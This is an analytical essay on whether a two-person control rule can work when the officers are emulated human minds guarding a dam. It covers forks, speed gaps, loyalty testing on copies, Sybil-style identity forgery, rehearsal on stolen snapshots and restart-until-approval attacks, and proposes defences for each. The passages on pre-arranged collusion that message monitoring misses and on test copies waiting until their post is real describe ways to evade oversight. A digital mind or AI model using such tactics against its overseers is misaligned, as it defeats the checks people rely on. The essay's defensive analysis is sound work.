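Counting running emulations is the easiest method, and it gives two as soon as technicians start A1 and A2. Philosophers who accept branching, the idea that one person can divide into several, get nearly the same result. *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* (Wiley, 2023) compares copying a mind to cell division, which leaves two cells and no original. Wiley regards a person as a pattern that can run in more than one place, so A1 and A2 would be one person running twice until their states differed. Slightly different camera views would be enough, so on Monday morning they would become two people almost at once.

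*Branching Is Not a Bug; It's a Feature* (Walker, 2020) defends branching on moral grounds, especially its importance for criminal punishment. On a theory that forbids branching, a murderer might escape guilt by ordering a copy of himself, because neither of the resulting people would be him.

In a paper on duplicated brains, Bostrom argues that two brains in exactly the same state have two experiences. If they had only one between them, someone could copy a brain in severe pain without adding any pain to the world. But he sets aside whether there would be one person or two, since one person might have two indistinguishable experiences at once.

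### One vote for all the copies

Election law has a reason to count lineages instead. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) write that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either modify the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the duplicates. Under the heading "One Upload, One Vote", the forum essay *3. Uploading* proposes that all copies of one biological person share one vote, one set of human rights and one unit of moral worth.

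In *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, Goldwater argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, in which case one person could have many instances, just as a book can have many copies. On that view, A1 and A2 might be one person, and consulting both would be like looking up a fact in two copies of the same book.

Under a lineage count, A1 and A2 could never serve together. A clerk with accurate records could easily apply this rule, and it would exclude the most dangerous pairs. But it would also exclude two forks who had lived apart for forty years, while admitting A1 and B1 even if the same instructors had taught both that the dam has two separate gauges. A shared vote stops a lineage from gaining power by multiplying, but the concern at the dam is that a second copy may add too little as a check on the first.

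### Parfit on degrees of connection

Parfit held that psychological links matter more than identity. His view rests on a distinction, which Shulman quotes, between connectedness and continuity. Connectedness consists of direct psychological links, and continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. An old woman may remember nothing of her childhood and still be continuous with the child she was, if she remembers her middle age and in middle age she remembered her childhood.

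Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, similarly allow identity to come in degrees. On this view, a man of thirty shares part of his identity with the boy he was at ten. He shared more of it at twenty and will share less at forty. They also describe Parfit's thought experiment about a series of cases in which two people's memories are mixed in every proportion. Parfit thought that which of the two people exists in the middle of the series was an empty question.

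For A1 and A2, this suggests asking how much they still share instead of whether they are one person or two. But a general measure of connection could mislead the ministry. After a year apart, the forks would have thousands of different memories of meals, journeys and conversations, yet both might still believe in the two gauges. If A2 had instead spent one afternoon inside the dam and seen the single sensor, she would still be strongly connected to A1 but would catch the mistake.

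### Independence of judgement

The two-person rule depends on someone who will notice a wrong act and refuse to join it. The ministry can't use theories of identity to determine whether A2 would do so, because philosophers devised them for other questions, such as who survives an operation or who deserves punishment. Agreement on those questions also seems distant. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival. The respondents thought emulation was the method of revival most likely to arrive first, but disagreed about whether it would really revive anyone.

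For this purpose, A2's judgement is independent of A1's if A2 is no more likely to fail when A1 fails than at other times. The table compares this standard with the two simpler counts. Its last column is an inference, since no one has measured any of these pairs.

| Pair | Running emulations | Lineages | Independence of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies running in step | 2 | 1 | None |
| Week-old forks | 2 | 1 | Little, except for random slips |
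| Forks that have lived apart for 20 years | 2 | 1 | Possibly substantial |
| A1 and B1, with the same instructors | 2 | 2 | Probably substantial, except for errors in their training |

### What a fork inherits

Some of what A1 and A2 share at the split is easy to remove. Both know every password that A knew, so the ministry should give each of them different new passwords before she starts work. A machine should choose these, because A1 could probably guess what sort of password A2 would invent. Security questions about a first school or a grandmother's name won't keep one fork out of the other's account, since both remember A's childhood.

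The new secrets stay separate only if the forks can't read each other's memories. *Coalescing Minds* (Sotala and Valpola, 2012) notes that most earlier writers gave copies no special means of sharing new information. It then describes a direct link between minds that would eventually let each consciously recall whatever the other could, and suggests that two minds might use the link to assure each other that they are committed to a common goal. The ministry would have to forbid such links between paired officers.

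Other inheritances last longer:

| What both forks inherit | What weakens it | How soon |
|---|---|---|
| Passwords and combinations | Separate replacements | The same day |
| A debt | Payment or cancellation | Perhaps months |
| A secret that invites blackmail | Disclosure | Perhaps never |
| A plan agreed before the split | One fork's change of mind | Perhaps never |
| A grudge | Separate experience | Often years |

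It is unclear who would owe A's debts. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the law holds people responsible for what their earlier selves did, and suggest that closely related copies might share responsibilities in a similar way. A creditor could then pursue both A1 and A2, and both would have a reason to take the speculator's money until somebody paid the debt.

Blackmail is more dangerous because one threat could give an enemy control of both officers, and the second key is meant to protect the valley from an enemy who controls only one. Suppose A took a bribe as a young engineer and someone kept the bank record. If both forks inherit her guilt, a blackmailer can use that record to threaten them both. If A1 confesses, the blackmailer can no longer use it against A2 either, although A2 must share the disgrace. A threat to A's daughter would also frighten both forks, and neither could end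 it by confessing.

A plan made before the split may be harder to detect than anything else the forks inherit. A might decide before the scan that if two of her copies ever control a spillway, both will approve the first order that arrives after the spring equinox. Two forks who separately receive the same bribe must predict each other's choice, but A1 and A2 each remember deciding what both would do. They can accept new passwords, pass their interviews and wait for the date without contacting each other, so an investigator who recorded every message between them would find no evidence of the plan.

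Such a plan weakens only gradually over time. Either fork can spoil it by changing her mind, and neither can safely ask whether the other has changed hers. The ministry could avoid many such plans by using a template saved before A heard of the post. It would then have to train A1 and A2 for the job after the split. This would cost more but would let different instructors teach them.

### How slowly character changes

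A1 might work with a minister whom A resented and come to forgive him, while A2, who never sees him again, stays bitter. Nobody has watched two forks diverge this way, so the nearest evidence comes from twins and from people who take the same personality questionnaire twice. Adult identical twins' scores on broad traits such as conscientiousness typically correlate at about 0.45. When adults repeat a questionnaire after about seven years, their two sets of scores typically correlate at about 0.7. The correlation between repeat scores falls further over several decades, though studies differ on how far.

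These figures allow a crude estimate of how similar two forks remain. Suppose A1 and A2 each drift from the template as an ordinary adult drifts from her earlier self, and that they drift independently. After seven years each would correlate with the template at 0.7, so they would correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, which is close to the figure for identical twins. At a steady rate of change, the correlation between them after one year would be 0.90. With the stakes assumed earlier, that is roughly the level at which a disloyal officer stops gaining by approaching her copy.

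The estimate probably exaggerates the change, because people don't answer a questionnaire identically twice in one week. If such noise alone limited the correlation to 0.8, the correlation between the forks' underlying traits would take nearly three years to fall to 0.90 and would be about 0.77 after seven. The same correction would raise the twins' figure only to about 0.56. Forks who shared an office, a superior and a newspaper might also drift in the same direction. Conscientiousness questionnaires are also a poor guide to whether someone would refuse a fortune.

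A single event can make forks diverge much faster. If a flood killed A2's closest friend, she might check every later spillway order more carefully than A1 would. But both forks could keep their false belief about the gauges for twenty years if nobody corrected it. A fixed waiting period would therefore be a poor way to certify a pair.

### Testing the pair

The ministry could instead measure how often the forks fail together:

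1. Technicians save the states of A1 and A2 at the same moment.
2. Examiners from outside A's lineage write a set of staged orders. Some orders are sound, some contain a defect, and some arrive with a bribe or a threat.
3. For each order, technicians start one test copy from A1's save and one from A2's. They give both the same papers and keep them from communicating.
4. The examiners record every failure by either test copy, and every order on which both fail.

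Human officers couldn't take a test of this size, because 3,000 trials at one staged crisis a day would take more than eight years. Test copies could face all the orders in parallel. Bostrom and Shulman similarly point out that copying AI agents with the same goals provides large datasets for predicting what those agents will do.

Suppose the forks never fail together in n independent trials. If their true rate of joint failure were p, the probability of such a clean record would be

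(1 − p)ⁿ

If the forks never fail together in n independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on their joint failure rate is about 3/n. At a rate of p, the chance of seeing no joint failures is about e^(−pn), which equals 5 percent when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Examiners would therefore need about 3,000 trials without a joint failure to show that the rate is below one in 1,000. If the forks failed together once, the bound would rise to about 4.7/n, and the examiners would need about 4,700 trials.

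A low rate of joint failure doesn't prove that A2 adds anything. If A1 and A2 each approved only one in 2,000 defective orders, but always the same ones, the pair would meet the standard of one in 1,000 without A2 ever correcting A1. The examiners must therefore also check what A2 does when A1 fails. Suppose each fork approves 100 out of 10,000 defective orders. If their failures were independent, about one order would be approved by both. If 60 are approved by both, A2 misses 60 percent of A1's mistakes.

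Proving near-independence would take more work. To show that A2 misses fewer than 1 percent of A1's mistakes, the examiners would need about 300 mistakes by A1, all of them caught by A2. If A1 fails on one defective order in 100, that requires about 30,000 trials.

### When 3,000 trials are really 30

The 3/n bound applies only to independent trials, and repeated trials on one template may not be independent. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines deterministic emulations of one person in identical simulated surroundings, with the same list of random numbers for each run, so that every run produces the same life. If the examiners repeated one staged order under these conditions, they would learn no more from 3,000 trials than from one.

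Changing names and dates in the papers would help only a little, because an officer who trusts matching gauges in one flood will probably trust them in the next. Suppose the 3,000 orders fall into 30 types, and the forks respond identically to every order of the same type. The examiners then have 30 independent trials, and the upper bound on joint failure is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent. Writing more types of order would help more than running more copies. The examiners could also run the same orders past A1 and B1 to measure how much protection the ministry loses by choosing a fork, at least for the problems they thought of.

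The test copies may suspect a test. If A knew about the procedure before the scan, each copy could work out that thousands of copies like her face staged orders while only one holds the real office. A copy who can't tell which she is has a reason to behave well, so the suspicion may also deter the officer in the real post. But a patient traitor could wait for a sign that her post is real, one that the examiners can't fake.

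A good result also goes out of date. More time apart might make A1 and A2 better checks on each other, but becoming close friends at work might make them worse.

### What the test costs the copies

A test of 3,000 trials needs 6,000 test copies. If each runs for an hour, together they live through 250 days, some of it under threats against A's daughter, before technicians delete them. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that dying young may be a large deprivation for a digital mind that could have lived a long time. They also say it may be unclear whether an exact or nearly exact copy is a new person or another instance of the same one.

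How the ministry counts persons therefore affects the ethics of the test, even though it can't determine whether the two officers are independent. If every test copy is a person, the examiners end 6,000 lives to certify two officers. If the copies are just more instances of A1 and A2, who both survive, the loss may be closer to forgetting an hour. Shulman notes that some views would treat replacing an emulation with last night's copy as no worse than forgetting a night of carousing.

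Kent asks whether N identical lives are worth N times as much as one, or only about as much as one. Bostrom and Shulman hold that, other things being equal, two runs of a program produce twice as much conscious experience as one. The examiners couldn't avoid the problem by claiming that identical suffering counts only once, because a useful test needs trials that differ.

Consent would help, but it might not be enough. Bostrom and Shulman write that nobody should put an AI capable of informed consent to work without that consent. They also warn that consent doesn't reliably protect the AI, particularly if someone has engineered the consent. A could agree to unannounced tests before the scan, but her agreement might not justify deleting a copy who later asked to go on living. Technicians could instead store the test copies so that someone could restart them later.

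### Early deletion keeps forks alike

Shulman's plan to delete emulations before their values drift would let the ministry keep relying on the tests it had run on the template, but A2 would never have time to develop independent judgement. On the crude estimate above, if technicians replaced both officers with fresh copies of the template every month, the correlation between them would never fall below about 0.99. If the officers served for seven years, they might become useful checks on each other, but the evidence of their loyalty would be seven years out of date.

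The ministry could reduce this conflict by letting the forks diverge before fixing their states. A1 and A2 might spend several years in different jobs with different teachers. Technicians would then save both, and examiners would test the saves. Each day's officers would start from those two saves, so daily deletion would preserve both their values and the differences between them. The ministry would have to pay for the extra years and vet both forks again, because either might have become less trustworthy.

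Shulman suggests another approach for two countries that distrust each other. They would enforce a treaty through joint teams of copies from each side's lineage, and every member would have an independent way to alert the outside world. He would also regularly reset these teams to saved states. Resetting them wouldn't make one side's members more like the other's, because they come from different people.

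## When the two officers run at different speeds

Even two officers with independent judgement can't check each other if one acts before the other can react. The US Air Force can expect two humans to detect and stop each other's wrong acts promptly because their reactions take about the same time. If the host operator runs A2 a thousand times faster than A1, A2 may finish a wrong act before A1 notices it has begun.

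### The reaction-time formula

Suppose A1, the slower officer, needs t seconds of her own time to notice a wrong act and stop it. Let k be the speed ratio between the two officers. Before A1 can intervene, A2 has

k × t

seconds of her own time in which to act unopposed. The table takes t as 2 seconds, roughly long enough to see a wrong command on a screen and press a stop button.

| Speed ratio | A2's time while A1 reacts | A1's time while A2 lives a year |
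|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 seconds | 1 year |
| 8 | 16 seconds | 46 days |
| 100 | 3 minutes 20 seconds | 3.7 days |
| 1,000 | 33 minutes | 8.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 23 days | 32 seconds |

At a ratio of 1,000, A1 is present, qualified and alert, but A2 is in effect alone. Since the opportunity to act alone already counts as a violation, a strict inspector could find this pair in violation for its whole shift. Harder checks leave A2 alone for longer. If A1 needs ten minutes to find a wrong figure in a report, A2 experiences almost a week in that time.

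The formula gives the time A2 has to think and plan, but the speed of the machinery also limits what she can do. If A1 runs at human speed, A1's two seconds are two seconds on the wall clock, and a spillway gate that takes ten minutes to rise will barely have moved. Software responds faster. If A2 needs five seconds of her own time to write a command, she can write 400 of them in her 33 minutes. A system that takes a tenth of a second to process each command will carry out only 20 in A1's two seconds, but a single command might be enough to delete an emulation's only saved state.

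The gap does less harm when A2 makes an honest mistake, because an honest officer would wait for A1 to check her work. But a ten-second check by A1 lasts nearly three hours for A2, and a procedure with 40 checks would keep her waiting for more than four and a half days. Even a conscientious officer might start to skip some of the checks.

### How large the gap could be

In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson reasons that a brain uses many slow parts working at once, so faster electronics could speed up an emulation at a cost roughly proportional to its speed, perhaps up to a million times human speed. Beyond that, the cost would rise faster than the speed. Within the proportional range, an hour of an emulation's experience costs about the same at any speed, so a ministry would pay little extra to have A2 think sooner.

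Hanson (2016) estimates in *The Age of Em* that the typical emulation would run at 1,000 times human speed. In a talk about the book, he explains this speed as a compromise. Faster emulations would have to stay close together to avoid noticeable signal delays, while the jobs of much slower ones would change soon after they finished training. He calls the figure his best guess, and it assumes an economy that doubles every month. A ministry in a slower-growing economy might have less reason to run its officers so fast.

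He also expects speeds to cluster at standard levels, each about eight times as fast as the one below, because emulations who often talk to each other benefit from running at similar speeds. In the example above, officers one level apart would have a gap of only 16 seconds. But he expects leaders to run faster than their subordinates, and emulations who deal with humans to run at about human speed. So A1, who talks to the police and the farmers, might run at human speed while A2, who negotiates with other emulations, runs a thousand times faster.

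The faster officer would experience the extra time and could use it to think. Bostrom and Shulman hold that subjective time is proportional to the speed of computation, and that running the same computation in half the time produces the same experience. In a passage from *Superintelligence* quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), Bostrom writes that an emulation running at 10,000 times human speed could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and that one running at a million times human speed could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

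### Keys, arguments and training

One human can't reach both launch keys within the short interval allowed, but that interval wouldn't stop A2 if she had stolen the command that turns A1's key. At a ratio of 1,000, a two-second interval gives her 33 subjective minutes, long enough to find out why the second command failed, if it did, and try again.

Moving the switches farther apart wouldn't help much either. A signal travelling at the speed of light takes almost seven milliseconds to reach a switch 1,000 kilometres away and return, which A2 would experience as nearly seven seconds. But she could send the distant command slightly early so that both commands arrived together.

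A2 may also try to persuade A1 to sign. If she asks in the morning for a meeting nine hours later, she has a year of her own time to draft supporting reports, search for precedents and prepare a reply to every objection she expects. During the meeting, each time A1 stops to think for three seconds, A2 has 50 minutes to prepare her next answer. Hanson writes on Overcoming Bias that the more important a negotiation or argument is, the more an emulation can gain from a faster mind.

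A1 can't treat a polished argument as a sign of betrayal, because long preparation may just make an honest case clearer. A stated standard protects her better, because if it requires a police report, no argument can substitute for one.

A2's qualifications would also expire quickly. The 15 months allowed between nuclear surety courses would pass for her in about 11 hours of real time. In two and a half days she would live seven years, and her character might drift from the template as much as an ordinary adult's character changes in that time, while A1 would hardly have changed. Examiners would have to retest her almost continuously to know whether she was still loyal.

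### A partner who is paused

If the host operator pauses A1, the speed ratio has no upper limit. Her state is still in the computer's memory and her credentials are still valid, so the duty list may include her, but she sees nothing. An alarm that might wake a sleeping human officer can't wake her, because no part of her is running to hear it. When the operator resumes her, the only sign of the pause may be a jump in the clock.

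Requiring A1 to be running wouldn't solve the problem, because she could run extremely slowly. Hanson expects a lower limit on useful speeds, since even a very slow emulation needs memory to store its state. AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth* reports his estimate that the slowest emulations would run at between a millionth and a hundred-trillionth of human speed. Even at a millionth, A1 would experience an eight-hour shift as about 0.03 seconds, which is less than the human reaction time Hanson gives, a tenth of a second.

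A better test would have the critical system ask A1 a question about the work every minute or so and lock if she didn't answer in time. A correct answer would show that she was running fast enough to follow, though she might still miss a wrong act between questions. The questions would have to reach her without passing through A2, who is a fork of the same woman and could probably imitate her answers.

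### A fast watcher over a slow actor

The same gap can be useful if the slower officer does the work and the faster one watches. If A2 runs 1,000 times faster than A1 and takes two seconds of A2's own time to react, A1 has only two milliseconds of her own time before A2 can stop her. A2 could spend half an hour comparing a command with the procedure while less than two seconds passed for A1. In the passage quoted in *On the potential of superfast minds*, a mind at 10,000 times human speed watches a dropped teacup fall for several hours. A fall of one metre would actually last about 75 minutes for such a mind, which is still ample time to think.

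No human partner could supervise A1 so closely. But A1 can't supervise A2 in return, so the pair has lost the mutual check that the rule requires. In his post, Hanson also expects that when emulations of different speeds meet, the slower one will be easier to read than the faster one. A subordinate might even have to give her boss direct access to the hardware that registers her emotions, while the boss hides her own. A1 would then have little chance of noticing that A2 had become nervous or evasive.

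The ministry could limit A2's power by letting her stop commands but never issue them. She couldn't open the spillway alone, but a disloyal A2 could still block an order that the city needed. The job would also be extremely dull, since eight hours of A1's work would last A2 333 days, and few people could stay attentive for that long. A2 could instead run at A1's speed between commands and speed up only to examine each one, since Hanson expects emulations to be able to change speed temporarily. Twenty half-hour checks would then make her working day eighteen hours long, which is still too much for one officer but far less than 333 days.

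The two officers could check each other again if whichever one was acting ran slowly while the other ran quickly. None of the sources proposes this arrangement, and it would work only if the critical system rejected commands from the faster officer.

### Four remedies

Suppose a critical procedure has 40 steps, A2 needs 30 seconds of her own time for each, and A1 needs 10 seconds of hers to check it. A1 runs at human speed and A2 runs a thousand times faster. This example ignores any delay in the machinery.

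| Arrangement | Clock time for 40 steps | A2's free time during one check | If a step is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 1.2 seconds | 2.8 hours | It takes effect |
| Both run at human speed | 27 minutes | 10 seconds | A1 has a human partner's chance to stop it |
| Both run at 1,000 times human speed | 1.6 seconds | 10 seconds | The same |
| The system waits for A1 | 7 minutes | 2.8 hours | A1 can stop it |
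| The operator pauses A2 during each check | 7 minutes | None | A1 can stop it |
| A1 reviews the log afterwards | 1.2 seconds, then 7 minutes of review | 2.8 hours | A1 can only report it |

**A common clock.** Before the task, the host operator brings both officers to the same speed, and the critical system stays locked until an independent clock confirms the match. If A1 is a biological human, the operator can only slow A2, but the operator could temporarily move an emulated A1 to faster hardware. Speeding her up is attractive in an emergency because two officers running a thousand times faster than humans would have almost a week to deliberate before a ten-minute deadline. They would still have to wait for the police to search the valley at human speed. A common clock restores the conditions under which two humans can prevent a wrong act, but A2 may already have spent a year preparing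 before the speeds were matched.

With paced commands, A2 keeps her speed, but the system accepts only one step at a time. It displays the step, fixes its text so that A2 can't alter it, and waits for A1's approval. Otherwise A2 would have more than eight minutes of her own time to change an order in the half second between A1's last look and her approval. A timer would be weaker than active approval, because one that followed the wall clock would keep running while A1 was paused. Pacing prevents a wrong step on the system it covers, but it doesn't stop A2 from using her 2.8 hours between steps to look for another way in or to tamper with the display A1 relies on.

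To remove those free hours, the operator can pause A2, the faster officer, after each command until A1 has checked it. A2 would experience no delay. But she can't watch A1 while she is paused, so the system should only let A1 read the step and approve or refuse it during that time.

Frequent pauses would also separate A2 from her society. If her friends run as fast as she does, she would miss almost six weeks of their lives during an hour's pause. A Gizmodo article that quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg raises the question of whether a human emulation would have a right to live in real time. If A2 had that right, the ministry would need her consent to pause or slow her, and should obtain it before appointing her.

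Reviewing a complete log afterward lets A2 work at full speed, but it can reveal a wrong act only after it has happened. The prospect of review may deter an officer who fears punishment, but this method is better suited to reversible acts than to opening the spillway. The log must also be kept where A2 can't edit it, since she would have plenty of time to do so.

Emulations could leave unusually good records. Hanson expects that they could afford to save a copy at least every five minutes of their own time, and suggests that courts could use these copies to establish what someone knew or intended. At A2's speed, that would mean a copy every 0.3 seconds of clock time, or 12,000 an hour. But A1, running at her normal speed, would need almost six weeks without sleep to replay one clock hour of A2's life. A ministry would have to review a sample or give the work to a faster reviewer, whom A1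 couldn't easily check either.

The first three remedies also require someone to know how fast each officer is running. A1 can't tell by introspection, because her thoughts feel the same at any speed. She could compare her sense of time with an outside clock, but only if the host operator lets the true time reach her. Hanson says that giving emulations votes in proportion to their speed would require intrusive monitoring. Pairing officers by speed would require similar monitoring. Bostrom and Shulman argue more generally that society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, including privately owned computers.

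## How copying could defeat the rule from outside

Suppose the ministry has avoided all these problems and appointed A1 and B1, who come from different people, had different instructors and run at the same speed. B1 would notice a missing police report and turn the speculator away. The speculator could still get his flood if he, or someone he pays, can copy an officer or control the computers she runs on. The attacks on emulated officers described here are inferences from computer security and from what emulation would make possible.

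### One mind under two names

The dam's control system receives only a message in A1's name and a message in B1's name, and it opens the gates if both approve. Nuclear weapon software works similarly. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020) requires two distinct human affirmations before the software sends the final signal to launch or release a weapon. That requirement covers only the actions, and other directives have to ensure that two people are present. If a copy of A sends the message in B1's name, the dam's system will register approval from two officers even though both approvals came from the same mind.

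Computer scientists call this a Sybil attack. *The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's 2002 paper about networks of strangers' computers, defines it as the forging of multiple identities. Such networks often give the same task to several members so that one dishonest member can do little harm. That protection fails if several of those members are actually one machine.

A network could test its members by setting them tasks that one machine couldn't do alone, such as solving several hard puzzles at once. But an attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest honest member can pass as ten members. If the tests happen at different times, he can pass as any number by reusing the same machine. If new members need only three existing members to vouch for them, three dishonest members can admit as many false ones as they like. Douceur concludes that only a trusted authority can rule out false members,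 except under conditions that no large network could meet.

Emulations would make such tests even less useful. Two examiners could interview "A1" and "B1" at the same time and both be talking to copies of A. Even a single copy could answer both examiners in turn without a noticeable pause if it ran 1,000 times faster than they do.

*A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* agrees with Douceur that only trusted certification could eliminate the attack, but notes that he gives no method for ensuring that each entity receives exactly one identity. In practice, certifiers do this by hand or in person, and they must also find and cancel stolen identities. The survey raises cost as a concern in large systems, but it would hardly matter for two officers. A bigger problem is that meeting an emulation in person proves little, because the host operator can give a copy of A any face and voice.

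The certifier would therefore have to watch technicians scan B, then keep a register of every save, start, pause, move and deletion that followed. Before accepting an order, the control system would check that the emulation in each post came from the right scan.

Douceur also warns against relying on a certifier without realizing it. One storage network identified computers partly by their internet addresses, so its security depended on how another organization allocated them, and a proposed change to the address system would have undermined that security. A ministry might similarly assume that nobody could run a second B1 because only two machines in the country were powerful enough. It would lose that protection if someone built a third.

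Even a careful register would include only the copies that somebody reported. In *FAQ on LoadBear's Instrument of Precommitment*, a piece of fiction set in 2040, LoadBear imagines a man who lets anyone download and run his mind. He counts 2,387 running copies but admits that a complete census may be impossible, because people could start others in secret. The ministry can reject orders from unregistered copies, but it can't prove that no such copies exist.

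One mind has both officers' access, so the rule no longer prevents one person from acting alone. Its other three functions then fail too, because there is no second person to catch an error, report a betrayal or hold out if an enemy captures the first.

### Keys that a copy doesn't inherit

Each officer also needs a signing key, a secret number she uses to mark her approvals so that others can check they are hers. If B1 has memorized her key, every later copy of her will know it too. Replacing shared secrets after a fork doesn't solve this, because somebody may copy her again. The ministry should keep the key in a device outside her mind. B1 could ask the device to sign an order but would never see the key, so a snapshot, or saved state, of her wouldn't contain it.

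Armed forces already use such devices. The U.S. Army's *ATP 6-02.75* (2020), a manual on managing cryptographic keys, describes a processor that generates and stores keys and records its own activity. An operator must unlock it with a separate ignition key, and it erases its secrets if anyone removes the cover. This erasure mechanism would make a good tamper seal for B1's device, but it would also let a saboteur silence her by breaking the seal, which could be disastrous if the city needed the spillway open.

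People who handle the most sensitive cryptographic keys also follow a two-person rule. *Two-Person Integrity*, a Navy training text, requires two authorized people to be present whenever anyone handles keying material. The material is kept in a container with two combination locks, and nobody may hold both combinations. A U.S. Air Force instruction applies two-person integrity to Top Secret keys and to the equipment that generates them. The ministry could treat templates the same way, since anyone who has B's template and a suitable computer can produce another B1.

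Split knowledge divides the secret itself. To split a key K, a machine chooses a random string of bits R of the same length. One custodian receives R and the other receives

K ⊕ R

where ⊕ means changing each bit of K wherever R has a 1. Either share alone reveals nothing about K, but applying the same operation to the two shares recovers it. If K encrypts B1's stored snapshots, neither custodian can restart her alone.

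The shares still have to be combined on some computer, and whoever controls that computer can keep a copy of the whole key. Split knowledge is therefore better for locking away snapshots than for approving orders. For approvals, each officer should have her own complete key, and the dam should require both signatures.

### Rehearsing on a private copy

Suppose the speculator pays a technician for last Friday's snapshot of B1 and starts it on a computer with no outside connection. He offers the copy money. She refuses and tries to report him, but her message reaches no one. He deletes her and starts again with a larger sum, then with a story about a friend in debt, then with a threat to B's son.

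With the stakes assumed earlier, A1 would need to be more than 90 percent sure of her partner, so she wouldn't approach a stranger. Suppose the speculator tries 1,000 approaches and finds one that 96 out of 100 fresh copies of B1 accept. If he shares it with A1, she can be confident enough to approach the real B1. The risk of exposure had deterred her, but the speculator's failed attempts carried no such risk.

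Rehearsing on copies can also weaken the rule's protection against deception and coercion. A forger could show copies one false police report after another until he found one that B1 wouldn't question. If the speculator prefers threats to bribes, he can test them on the copies to learn which one works, then use it to control the second key without ever holding B1 prisoner.

The speculator is using Shulman's method of testing loyalty, so the examiners' results would help anyone who wanted to corrupt the officer. Any test copies they stored could be used for more rehearsals. For an officer running at human speed, the five-minute saves that Hanson expects would add more than 100,000 snapshots a year.

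Signing devices can't prevent rehearsal, because a private copy doesn't need to sign anything. Preventing it requires keeping fewer snapshots, encrypting them under split keys and recording every access. Existing software rules provide only part of this protection. The Department of the Air Force lets developers transport critical software on write-once discs, but they must check each disc against the original, bit for bit, using different software from the program that wrote it. These precautions would reveal an altered snapshot, but a thief who wants to practise on B1 has no reason to alter the snapshot.

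A stolen snapshot becomes less accurate as B1 lives on. If the ministry discovers the theft, it can warn her that anyone who makes her an unusually persuasive offer may have practised on the copy, and Friday's copy won't have heard that warning. But B1 will still love B's son, so the threat that worked on the copy may work on her too.

### Asking until she agrees

An attacker who controls B1's computer doesn't need to find a better argument. He can save her just before she opens a defective order and see what she decides. If she refuses, he restores the snapshot and shows her the order again. If she has a chance p of approving it on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of at least one approval in n runs is

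1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1 percent chance per run, 500 runs give a 99.3 percent chance of approval, and the attacker needs 100 runs on average.

| Chance of approval per run | 100 runs | 500 runs | 5,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 99.3% | Nearly 100% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 39% | 99.3% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 4.9% | 39% |

If each run takes ten minutes of B1's time and he runs her 1,000 times faster than a human, 500 runs take five minutes. B1 will remember only the run in which she approved.

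The calculation depends on the runs being independent. B1 might approve one defective order in 100 only because she always trusts a certain official stamp. She would then refuse a defective order without that stamp all 500 times she saw it. Repetition helps the attacker only to the extent that her judgement varies between runs, for example because she reads a different page first. The same variation is useful when it lets one copy catch another's mistake.

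Repetition defeats the rule's protection against errors, because B1 will eventually miss a defect that she would catch 99 times out of 100. It also defeats deterrence, because if she decides to report the order, the attacker can end the run before her message leaves the computer.

Restarts might not look suspicious, since Shulman would reset his treaty monitors regularly so that their own side couldn't use what they learned to attack the country they inspected. B1 needs the same independent alarm he would give the monitors, because restoring her snapshot can't recall a message that has already reached someone else.

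The main defence is to allow B1 only one answer to each order, and to record that answer in her signing device, where restoring her mind can't change it. The device would number the order, show it to her once and start a clock. If she hadn't approved the order by the deadline, the device would record a refusal and never sign it. Counting only the answers she sent wouldn't work, since the attacker could stop each run just before she refused.

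He might also reword the order and submit it as a new one. The device should treat all requests to open the same gates during the same flood as one order, unless someone outside the pair agrees that new evidence justifies asking again. The Department of the Air Force already requires weapon software to overwrite an authorization code in memory after transmitting it, which is a limited safeguard against reuse.

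Rehearsal could still defeat the single-answer rule. The attacker could run private copies from B1's latest snapshot until one approved, then restore the real B1 to that snapshot and give her the same inputs and random numbers that copy received. If the emulation were deterministic, she would approve at the first attempt, and the device would record only one question and one answer. To prevent this, the emulation should draw fresh random numbers from hardware that the attacker can't predict or control. B1 would then have only her usual 1 percent chance of approving.

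### The operator who can reach both officers

A host operator who controls both officers' computers could carry out any of these attacks. He could also replace a police report before they read it, pause one of the officers, or edit their minds. The signing devices might keep their keys secret from him, but he could still edit B1 so that she asks for a signature, and her device couldn't detect the edit.

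Under the U.S. Air Force's standard, a technician who can reach both officers during a night shift violates the rule even if he touches nothing, because he is effectively alone with the system. He can undermine all four of the rule's functions. The ban on entry controllers forming a team with people inside the zone applies even more strongly to him, because he controls which documents, visitors and copies reach the officers. Denying him a vote isn't enough, because he can control the people who have one.

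The rules for weapon software offer some protection against such insiders. When software can initiate or alter a signal that readies a weapon, the Department of the Air Force calls for a separate team to look for sabotage. The team can't belong to the same company as the developers, and the developers can't hire its former members for at least three years. The team should rebuild the program from its source code and compare the result with the delivered version, bit for bit. If it finds signs of sabotage, it reports directly to the safety office.

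The ministry could use the same procedure to check the emulator, the program that runs A1 and B1. But B1's mind has no source code that an inspector can read, and it changes whenever she learns something. Weapon software must return to a safe state if it detects an unauthorized change to its code, but a few thousand altered synapses in B1's mind might look like the effects of ordinary learning.

A stronger protection is to host the two officers with separate operators that have different owners, staff and suppliers. The table shows the chance that people willing to join a plot control both approvals, though they would still have to find one another. It assumes that one person in a thousand, whether officer or technician, would be willing, and that each person's willingness is independent. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented.

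| Who can control the officers' computers | Cases per million |
|---|---|
| One technician for both officers | 1,001 |
| One technician for each officer | 4 |
| Two technicians for each officer, who must act together | 1 |

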